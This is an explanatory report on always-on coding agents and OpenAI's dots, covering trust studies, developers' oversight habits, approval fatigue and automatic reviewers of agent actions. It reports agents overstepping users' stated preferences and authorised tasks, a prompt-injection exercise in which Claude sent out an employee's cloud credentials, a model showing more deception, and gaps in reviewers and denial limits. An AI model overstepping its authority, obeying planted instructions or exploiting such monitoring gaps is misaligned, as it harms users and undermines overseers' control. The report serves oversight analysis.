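Users trust an agent less when it oversteps their stated preferences, even if it does no harm. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people week-long logs of an agent at work. In one log, a user had told the agent to ask before adding anything to a calendar, but it later added a study session without asking. The session was correct and didn't conflict with anything. When an agent went from respecting such preferences to overstepping them, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. In logs where the agent overstepped once and then behaved well again, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43.

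Current models are not good at avoiding this. The same researchers ran nine models through simulated weeks of work, using Codex and two other harnesses, and checked whether each model prepared, suggested or carried out work as the simulated user preferred. The best, Claude Opus 5, matched the preference 52.4% of the time. That model ran with reasoning switched off, but giving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more reasoning improved its work and did little to bring it closer to users' preferences.

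The study also contains the best evidence in favour of a mode like Persistent. Participants accepted only 26.7% of offers of correct help that competed with their current task, but 97.8% when the agent would do the work while they slept, even though they would have to correct the result in the morning. Real acceptance would probably be lower, because participants were reacting to written scenarios and never had to make the corrections. Still, the gap is very large and suggests that people would welcome overnight work if it waited for their review.

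Nobody has a good measure of whether a coding agent picks the right follow-up work. Google's *Measuring What Matters with Jules*, on its own coding agent, points out that public benchmarks test narrowly defined tasks, such as fixing a known bug, rather than broader goals. Part of *ProactBench* (2026) comes fairly close by testing whether a chat assistant can add a useful next step after the user has signalled that the task is complete. However, a good suggestion in a chat is much easier to produce than a good change to a large project.

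In the meantime, users can tell the agent more about what they want. In *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode*, Daniel Vaughan advises listing the project's goals, out-of-scope changes and preferred order of work in AGENTS.md. He expects the agent's choices to be only as good as its knowledge of the project. The advice is sensible, but the agent may read a list of forbidden changes and still make one, just as Claude Opus 5.5 read the restriction on the kitchen message and broke it.

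### What the agent knows about its user

The extract of WIRED's report posted on Slashdot and the other accounts of the code don't specify what "knowledge of the user" the agent would use to make its choices. Released versions of Codex already do something similar. TechRadar's *'Codex can now operate your computer alongside you'* describes an update that lets Codex propose useful work based on projects, connected plugins and memory.

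This information can help an agent anticipate what its user needs. For example, an agent that knows its user always tests on Fridays can better guess what to prepare on Thursday night. When Tang and colleagues gave models a graph of each user's past habits, overall accuracy in judging when to help rose from 53.7% to 60.1%, and accuracy in judging what kind of help to give rose from 31.2% to 39.6%.

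But the information that improves the guesses can be sensitive. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that records of screen activity carry a risk of surveillance. They let volunteers delete any screenshot, and filtered out passwords, names and other private details before releasing data. A coding agent's history could contain customer records from a debugging session, unreleased plans, or complaints about a colleague. The agent could also mix information that the user keeps separate. If a freelance programmer worked for two competing companies, an agent that remembered a solution from one could reuse it in the other's code overnight. The sandbox would not prevent this if the solution was in the agent's memory and the edit was inside the second project.

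Pulse shows what controls OpenAI has offered before. It required memory, and users could turn off either Pulse or memory. Gmail and Calendar were connected only if the user chose to connect them, and OpenAI said it would not train models on their contents. It did train on Pulse conversations if the user's general setting allowed that. Cards disappeared after a day unless the user saved or responded to them. These controls are reasonable for a briefing. A coding agent would also need separate memories for separate projects and a record of which memory led it to choose a task, so that users can trace unexpected changes.

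### Tasks that suit the mode

The most suitable tasks have a definite end that the agent can check and involve a lot of waiting. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* lists builds, deployments, filling in missing data and confirming that a change has reached an outside service, and describes the typical pattern as one minute of work followed by ten of waiting. OpenAI's guide to Goal mode, *Using Goals in Codex*, similarly recommends that feature for work where the user would otherwise keep typing "keep going" until some outcome was reached. Codex also stops pursuing a goal when it meets an obstacle that needs the user's input.

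Persistent mode is poorly suited to writing a proposal or designing an interface, because each step depends on what a person thinks of the last one. Without that feedback, the agent can only guess or keep asking. Monitoring is a better fit, but an imperfect one. The agent can easily check whether a website is working, but the task never finishes, so the user should set an end point, such as the day after a release.

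A task like "Make the build pass" has a clear end, but the template's instruction to look for useful follow-up work once the task succeeds does not. A user could get most of the benefit by letting Codex finish the original task and then only list its follow-up ideas for the morning, or prepare them as separate changes that are easy to discard.

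## Whether human approval still works as a check

The instructions for Persistent mode tell the model to stop and ask before making an external change the user hasn't authorised. This protects the user only if the model asks and somebody reads the request carefully enough to refuse a bad one. Studies of people who supervise coding agents suggest that they often don't read requests this carefully when requests are frequent. People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks them about a whole plan.

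### How developers supervise coding agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. The study found four forms of oversight. Developers set limits and standing instructions before handing over a task, which the paper calls a priori control. In co-planning, they agree on an approach with the agent and split the job into small pieces. In real-time monitoring, they watch the agent and step in, and in post hoc review, they check what it produced.

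The developers rarely monitored the agent in real time, and most never looked at its reasoning while it worked. They reviewed the results much more often, but took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed, and tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. But another read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on that person's knowledge of the code.

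Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are elsewhere. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch. Users can't watch an overnight run and have more to read in the morning, so the shortcuts would be more tempting.

Session logs record what people did rather than what they remembered. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and it stopped to ask a question in only about 3%.

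These users were clearly paying attention to results, but they were also present. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so a user could correct one mistake before the agent built on it. An agent that wakes every two minutes for eight hours could take 240 turns before anyone objects to the first. A correction may just add a detail the user had left out, so 46% of those turns would not necessarily go badly, but nobody would be there to add the missing details.

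The sample has other limits. A language model labelled the pushback, about 16% of the sessions came from the logging company's own project, and work that users abandoned entirely doesn't appear. Some faults also draw no pushback. When the agent wrote virtually all the code, users objected about as often as in other sessions, yet the saved changes introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote the code. Different kinds of project may explain part of the gap. But a security flaw is harder for a user to notice than a broken button, because it may have no visible effect until somebody exploits it.

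*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents about how they would like to supervise them. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from the agent only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and twelve about losing their own understanding of the code. The survey measured preferences in a small group, so it can't show that milestone checks catch more mistakes. It also didn't test whether people who prefer milestone check-ins would still want them in the middle of the night.

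### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and links this to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them closely. The figure comes from the company's usage data, according to *How we contain Claude across products*. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

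The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them. It also doesn't show whether people refuse the right requests. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and somebody who approved 93% would be refusing many safe actions. OpenAI's automatic reviewer assesses every request it receives and approves about 99%.

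Better evidence would come from planting a dangerous request among ordinary ones and seeing who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

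This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 93% figure. It probably exaggerates the problem, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the results while making its automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The drop during long sessions is consistent with approval fatigue, though testers who clicked through quickly may also have seen more prompts.

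Anthropic's analysis of real use supports the same conclusion but is less reliable. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% with the automatic reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in their logs, where the agent presenting its finished plan accounted for 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interruption. Users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, but it does suggest that they read plans.

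Experienced users' supervision also depends on their being present. According to Anthropic, they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it is working. This may work well during the day, but if the same user leaves the agent on overnight, its actions are still approved automatically while nobody is there to interrupt it.

### How often an automatic reviewer is wrong

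Anthropic's reviewer, called auto mode, doesn't check file reads and edits inside the project folder. Most other actions go to a model that quickly decides whether to allow or block them. If the model flags an action, it reviews the action again and reasons through the case. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't.

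The quick check alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4% in a sample of 10,000, but let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic also tested the whole system on 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and it missed nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

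The 17% miss rate applies only to overreaching actions. Suppose a persistent agent takes 20,000 ordinary actions in a month and attempts six that overreach. At Anthropic's error rates, the reviewer would on average stop five of the six. It would also stop 80 ordinary actions, so only about one block in 17 would be justified. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one overreaching action gets through during the month is 1 − 0.83⁶, or about two in three. The miss rate doesn't measure the harm such an action would do, which could range from deleting an unused branch to deleting a production database.

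Nine misses in 52 cases leave the true miss rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic drew the cases from actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged later.

Willison accepts that constant confirmations don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August test. A person would have been a poor backup in that experiment, as testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which makes sense if they have few enough requests to read each one properly.

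An automatic reviewer also has trouble when an attacker has tricked the user. In one of Anthropic's internal exercises, an employee pasted a malicious prompt from a colleague's email into Claude Code. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks actions against the user's request may not flag the transfer, because the instruction did come from the user. A network limit could block the transfer no matter who requested it.

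### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex's automatic reviewer handles requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as a blocked network request or an edit outside the project. The reviewer reads a shortened transcript that includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It weighs the action's likely harm against what the user asked for, following a written policy that covers leaked secrets, searches for credentials and irreversible damage, among other risks. It can therefore approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

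The reviewer approves or denies requests, except for some that always go to the user, such as requests for permission to control a desktop app. After a denial, Codex tells the main agent to find a materially safer method or stop and ask the user. If the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50 in the same turn, the harness interrupts the turn. The user can authorise one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

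The harness counts denials separately for each turn, so the limit would be weaker for a persistent agent. An agent denied twice at each of 240 wake-ups would accumulate 480 denials in a night without reaching the limit. Anthropic's version also counts denials across the session and hands over to a person after 20. OpenAI could fix this weakness by carrying the count from one turn to the next.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

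In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. Anthropic's reviewer caught 83% of overreaching actions, but Anthropic used real cases and OpenAI used synthetic ones, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better. People and automated attackers also misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. The OpenAI results are all for the version released in April 2026, which the company has since updated.

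In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. With Auto-review on, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%). With full access, 19.03% succeeded. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The test suggests that the sandbox and reviewer together give Codex users substantial protection. It is weaker evidence about how Codex now compares with Claude Code, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

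A reviewer's denial helps only if the agent doesn't look for a way around it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that starts each task just after a denial. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer, and it respected such restrictions more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added a separate monitor that can pause a Codex task and ask the user to review an action. The company warns that the monitor may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks, so an overnight agent could still stop and wait for its user.

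Auto-review doesn't check edits that the sandbox already allows, so it can't catch follow-up work that drifts from the user's request. Anthropic's reviewer also skips edits inside the project. The company accepts this gap because users can check those edits later through version control.

### Four arrangements for an overnight run

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) classifies coding agents partly by what a person still approves. If the agent is supervised, the person approves individual commands or risky steps. If it is autonomous, the person approves the finished result. If it starts tasks on its own, the person approves only the policies that govern it and any exceptions. Persistent mode is close to this last level, but its instructions still rely on approval for some individual actions. A user who leaves Codex running overnight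 has four main ways to arrange that approval.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it delays | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Any harmful request that the user reads and understands | All work that depends on an unanswered request | Dangers in requests the user approves without reading |
| Approve at milestones | A bad plan or an unwanted change of direction | Work after the next milestone | Harm between milestones |
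| Let an automatic reviewer decide | Most clearly dangerous requests | Little, unless it blocks necessary work | Misread permission, and poor work inside the sandbox |
| Review afterwards | Faults visible in the finished work | Only the decision to accept the work | Harm that has already happened |

Manual approval is safe overnight mainly because the agent stops at the first action that needs permission and waits for the user to wake up. In OpenAI's sample, 7.2% of actions needed permission, so the agent would stop at about its fourteenth action on average. With Auto-review, it would stop to ask the user about once in 3,300 actions. These rates depend heavily on the task and sandbox settings, but they show why people who want work done overnight don't want to approve every step.

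Asking for approval at milestones makes better use of a person's attention, but the agent would reach many of them while the user is asleep. A practical version is for the user to approve a plan in the evening and have the agent stop when it completes the plan or needs to depart from it. Software should enforce that stop. In a small test by Shukla and colleagues, Claude Code was given written instructions to check in before certain changes, but did so in only two of the four cases that required it. Their own agent, Hedwig, uses separate software to trigger check-ins. It checked in for all four, and also twice when it didn't need to. The test covered 11 file changes, and a language model decided which ones required a check-in.

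An evening plan also can't cover follow-up work the agent discovers at midnight, so that work would have to wait for a new plan in the morning.

Reviewing changes afterwards works well in a version-controlled project because the user can discard them, but reading them all is harder. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agent-written code took longer to understand than their own, and that they had to review it again after every fix. Automated code review can help, but OpenAI designed its code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss some faults. A clean report therefore doesn't justify skipping the important parts of a change.

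A morning review comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, making a payment or leaking a customer list. The user can restore a deleted database only if a backup survives, and even then may lose the latest records.

Other harms may leave no visible sign. Anthropic warns that when planted text leads an agent to send private data through a service it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. A user who reads every entry could still miss the theft. The agent's summary might not mention it either, since the agent may have treated the transfer as part of its task.

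For most overnight runs, it is probably best to let the agent edit a sandboxed project freely, have an automatic reviewer handle routine requests such as package downloads, and have the user inspect the finished changes in the morning. Software should hold irreversible actions until the user approves them. Anthropic is already stricter about sending code or secrets to outside destinations. Its reviewer is designed never to approve this, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

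Holding irreversible actions overnight would delay releases and messages by a few hours, which most projects can tolerate. It would not suit an agent that has to restore a website when it crashes overnight. For that job, the user could approve a short list of repairs in advance, such as restarting the server or returning to the previous version, and give the agent credentials that permit nothing else.

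## Dots, the always-on agents OpenAI released in September 2026

A month after WIRED's report, OpenAI released agents called dots to paying customers. It announced them on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its developer conference. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". A dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that keeps working on its user's goals between conversations and looks for ways to help before the user asks.

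Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and works from a separate computer and browser in the cloud. It can use over 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. Users can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams without losing context. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. After the user picks one, the dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it.

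Unlike OpenAI's earlier agents, dots can take the initiative on things the user never asked for. ChatGPT Work could already spend hours on a task, but only after someone had assigned it. Dots add background monitoring. They can also do some of Codex's work. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* suggests having one plan a change to an app, write the code and test it, so that the user has working changes to review.

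According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, people feel the real value of a dot when it delivers finished work before they have thought of asking. This is a bold aim, given that OpenAI had closed ChatGPT Pulse three months earlier after concluding that proactive features work best when users can steer them. Users can steer dots more than they could steer Pulse, by giving them goals and redirecting them, but a dot that acts before its user has thought of a task still has to guess what the user wants.

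### Availability and cost

OpenAI widened access quickly.

| Date | Who could use dots |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland; Business Premium users; Enterprise users whose administrator had switched dots on |
| 18 November 2026 | Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare users by default, unless their administrator opted out |
| 2 December 2026 | Plus subscribers worldwide, and users in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland |

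By the last of these dates, dots were also available on the cheaper Business Standard plan, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Personal subscribers have to be at least 18.

The November change made dots available by default in large organisations, where administrators had previously had to enable them. The effect is limited because each member still has to create a dot before it can do anything. Even so, an employee could now connect an always-on agent to work accounts even if nobody at the company had deliberately decided to allow it.

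ClawBeat's *Full Guide to OpenAI dots* (2026) lists three tiers of the Pro plan, at $100, $200 and $500. The $500 tier was apparently new, since Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent 'Dots'* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg story that covered the launch of dots and a $500 tier together. ClawBeat also states that only Pro subscribers could use dots, which was wrong even at launch.

For the first month, use of dots did not count towards the allowances of eligible plans, and OpenAI planned to set separate terms for each plan after that. For enterprise customers, Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the start of billing by eight weeks from 18 November, so a company that began on the first day would have had 107 days of free use. Administrators could use that time to find out how much their dots consume. The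 risk is that employees hand over a lot of routine monitoring while it is free and the company learns the price only in January.

List prices show roughly why metering matters. OpenAI charges developers $1 per million cached input tokens for GPT-6 Astra. An agent that woke every half hour with a context of 240,000 tokens would read 11.5 million tokens a day. Even if every token came from the cache, that would cost about $346 a month, more than the $200 Pro tier. OpenAI could hardly offer dots on the cheaper Plus plan if each one used that much, so dots probably read far less at each check, wake less often, or wait for an app to notify them. OpenAI's own costs are presumably also below its list prices, and many users will give their dots little to do.

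### Codex in the cloud and the status of Persistent mode

On the day it announced dots, OpenAI also changed Codex so that a task could continue in the cloud after the user closed their laptop. Before this, a programmer who started a long job on a laptop had to keep the laptop open, because a sleeping computer can't run the harness.

The change makes long tasks more convenient, but closing the lid no longer reliably stops the agent. It does not make Codex persistent in the sense WIRED described, because a task that moves to the cloud can run only until it is finished, while an agent in Persistent mode would then look for something else to do.

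Dots come much closer to that description. The section heading "Dots keep looking for ways to help", in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), could almost summarize Persistent mode's proactivity instructions. It is unclear from the public record whether dots use those instructions or any other part of the mode's code.

Circumstantial evidence suggests that Dots might share code with Persistent mode. Persistent mode's instructions were in the shared core of Codex, not just in its command-line tool. Dots also launched on GPT-6 Astra, the only model to which Codex version 0.154 offered its pause tool, and an agent that schedules its own checks needs something like that tool. But OpenAI had other good reasons to choose GPT-6 Astra, and a cloud service could wake its agents with a different scheduler, so the two products could easily share an idea without sharing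 code.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI has enabled Persistent mode in Codex. The last direct evidence is from early September, when OpenAI's servers still had the setting disabled. The launch of dots doesn't show that this has changed, because OpenAI could release an always-on agent in ChatGPT and still leave the Codex setting off or abandon it. For the same reason, a fault in dots would not show that Persistent mode had the same fault.

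### Pausing a dot

OpenAI tells users of dots, "You can pause it at any time." Users can also open Activity View to see the work in progress and redirect it.

Summer Yue could stop OpenClaw only from a computer in another room, whereas users can reach a dot through ChatGPT on the web, a phone or a desktop computer. But a dot runs on OpenAI's machines, so users could not kill its process themselves if the pause control failed.

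OpenAI's assurance covers when a user may press the control, but not how soon the work stops afterward. If a user pauses a dot halfway through sending 40 invitations, it might stop before the next invitation or only after the last one.

Pausing a dot also leaves its access in place. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a dot that has signed in to a website stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. Connected apps also give the dot access to the user's accounts. A user who no longer trusts a dot should pause it, disconnect its apps and clear its cookies. The same precautions make sense before deleting a dot, in case deletion doesn't close every session.

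### What a dot can reach

A dot starts on a computer separate from the user's, so a bad command there would mostly damage the dot's own workspace. By contrast, Codex running on a laptop with full access can delete the user's documents or read a stored key.

The danger comes from the accounts a dot can use. If those include an email service, a calendar and a company's files, the dot can change or delete things in all three without touching the user's laptop. The agent in the PocketOS deletion could have done the same damage from an isolated cloud computer, since it needed only a working token and a connection to the infrastructure provider.

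OpenAI limits some of this by giving dots read-only tools for the research they do on their own initiative. If software enforces the restriction, a dot that misjudges what its user wants can waste effort but can't change anything during that research. A dot comparing internet providers, for example, could read the user's bill but couldn't cancel the contract. Read-only tools still carry risk because they expose the dot to whatever text a website contains, and a request for a web page can include private information in its address. An instruction planted on a website could in principle make the dot send out data this way.

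Users can add Custom Rules, which require approval for specific actions or block them. A rule such as "never send email" protects users much better if it is an enforced limit than if a model has to interpret it. OpenAI also describes a separate check that runs before dots act and sounds similar to the automatic reviewer in Codex. This check would help with rules that need interpretation, such as "ask me before contacting a client", but would occasionally get them wrong.

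On 2 December, OpenAI let dots sign in to websites with saved logins, which extended their reach more than any other change. The dot asks to sign in, and the user checks the address and approves the login. OpenAI says that when the login comes from the password manager 1Password, the model isn't shown the password. A planted instruction therefore can't trick the model into revealing it.

An attacker who can influence a dot that is already signed in to an account doesn't need the password. Suppose a user approves a login to their internet provider so that the dot can look into a high bill. If the session lasts a month, the dot can still use the account three weeks later while working on an unrelated task, and a malicious page it reads then might direct it back to the account. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

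A user who approves one new login a week, on websites whose sessions last 30 days, will eventually give the dot access to about four accounts at a time (30 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.3). Few people would remember all of them. Xcelcor advises users to check which websites the dot may open, which password manager they have connected, what is stored in the dot's memory and whether OpenAI trains models on its work. Limiting the websites probably prevents the most damage, because it works even if the dot misunderstands its task.

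### When a dot has to ask

Some decisions always stay with the user. For instance, a dot can't change a password, so an attacker who misled it couldn't use it to lock its owner out that way. For other sensitive actions, the dot can do the preparation and then ask for approval. In OpenAI's example, a television drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot notices, checks whether the shop matches prices, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

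Such a request can work well for payments. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which stores a payment card for purchases inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, includes instructions for adding a card and for reviewing and approving purchases. The user sees the merchant, items and total before authorising the payment with biometrics, such as a fingerprint or face scan.

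Suppose an agent buying a $38 dishwasher part mistakenly fills in an order for ten. The user sees a total of $380 and refuses, which takes a few seconds and no technical knowledge. But a programmer asked to approve an unfamiliar command may need several minutes to work out what it would do, and may get dozens of such requests a day.

The fingerprint also makes the approval hard to bypass. A model can misread an instruction to ask first, or treat an earlier message as permission, but it can't supply its user's fingerprint. As long as the payment service refuses to charge the card without one, an agent that makes such a mistake can at most prepare an order that nobody approves.

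The screen is much less helpful for judging the agent's choice. The merchant, item and total may all look right even if the part fits a different model of dishwasher. The user also sees only the offer the agent selected and can't easily tell whether a planted instruction steered the agent to a particular shop. A dishonest seller with a convincing name could pass this check.

Dots can now sign in to websites, which may create another gap. Many shops store their customers' cards, so a signed-in dot might be able to place an order that the shop charges to the stored card without involving ChatGPT Wallet. The dot's general approval rules would then have to stop the purchase. Users who want the stronger check could remove their cards from shops that the dot can open, or add a Custom Rule that blocks purchases there.

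Payment approval also suits an agent that works overnight. An order for a dishwasher part can wait until morning with little harm. But a sale price on a flight may be gone by then, so users will be tempted to approve categories of purchase in advance. A spending limit would then matter more than the approval screen.

### How OpenAI secures its own persistent agents

In November 2026, OpenAI described on its developer blog how it secures the persistent agents its staff use. The design combines trusted services outside the agent, sandboxing, a separate identity for each agent, automatic review and logging.

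For example, the layers could work together to control an agent whose job is to restart a web server when it fails. A trusted service, a separate program that the agent can't modify, holds the key to the server. This service restarts the server when the agent asks, but would refuse to delete anything. The sandbox keeps the agent from contacting the server by another route. Because the agent has its own identity, the service can tell it apart from the engineer who set it up and give it fewer permissions. An automatic reviewer checks whether the restart fits the agent's assignment, and a log records the request for people to inspect later.

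The first layer still works when the agent has misunderstood its task or obeyed a planted instruction. If the agent requests a deletion, the request fails because the service offers only restarts. By contrast, a reviewer has to recognise that a deletion is wrong to stop it, and automatic reviewers miss some overreaching actions.

Ordinary users get part of this design.

| Layer | Codex on the user's computer | Dots |
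|---|---|---|
| Trusted services outside the agent | Only if the user sets them up | For passwords, with 1Password |
| Sandbox | Yes, though the user can loosen it | A protected workspace for each dot |
| Agent identity | No, Codex starts with the user's permissions | Not when the dot signs in with the user's own login |
| Automatic review | Yes, if the user turns it on | A separate check before the dot acts |
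| Logging | A transcript of each session | Activity View |

Codex users can copy some of OpenAI's settings from the sample configuration in its *Running Codex safely*. One line turns on automatic review, and another lets Codex write to the user's whole development folder. The second setting avoids many approval requests, but it also lets a mistake in one project damage others in that folder, so people who work for unrelated clients may prefer to leave it out.

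Identity is the hardest layer for an individual to reproduce. When a dot signs in with its user's login, the website treats the dot as the user, so it can't give the dot narrower permissions, and its records may not show which of them cancelled an order. Organisations have more options. OpenAI offers them specialist dots and is bringing these to Microsoft Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing a company's agents. A household has nothing similar unless the website lets customers create a second account with limited rights.

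Logs also protect a company better than they protect an individual. A security team can monitor hundreds of agents for unusual activity and investigate it the same day. An individual has to remember to check Activity View, but dots are most useful to people who would rather not check on them.

### Evidence from the first two months

The launch coverage mostly relays what OpenAI said about dots, so it gives little sense of how well they work. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports OpenAI's claim that dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems. Keverenge describes the company's demonstrations, which can show that a dot can suggest dinner at a good moment, but not how many bad suggestions it makes in a week.

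Independent figures on how many suggestions users accept, how many actions they have to reverse and how many important events dots miss would be far more informative than further examples of success. A tester could collect them by giving dots to a group of people for a month. Without such figures, the best guide is the research on similar agents, in which even strong models often stepped in too early or did more than the user had authorised. Dots may do better, since OpenAI built the product around this problem, but the company's description of its safeguards can't establish that.

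TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* notes that OpenAI announced dots less than a day after delaying another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported that the delayed model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Trouble staying within authorised tasks would be especially serious in an agent that looks for its own work and has access to its user's accounts.

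Dots launched on the older GPT-6 Astra, which had never tried to get around a reviewer's denial in OpenAI's own testing, so the delay is not direct evidence against them. The delay arguably shows OpenAI's safety tests working as they should, but it also shows that a newer model can be worse at staying within its authority. If OpenAI later moves a dot to another model, that model would inherit the dot's connected apps, memory and open sessions. Users who had learned over several months what they could safely leave to their dot would then have to check again.
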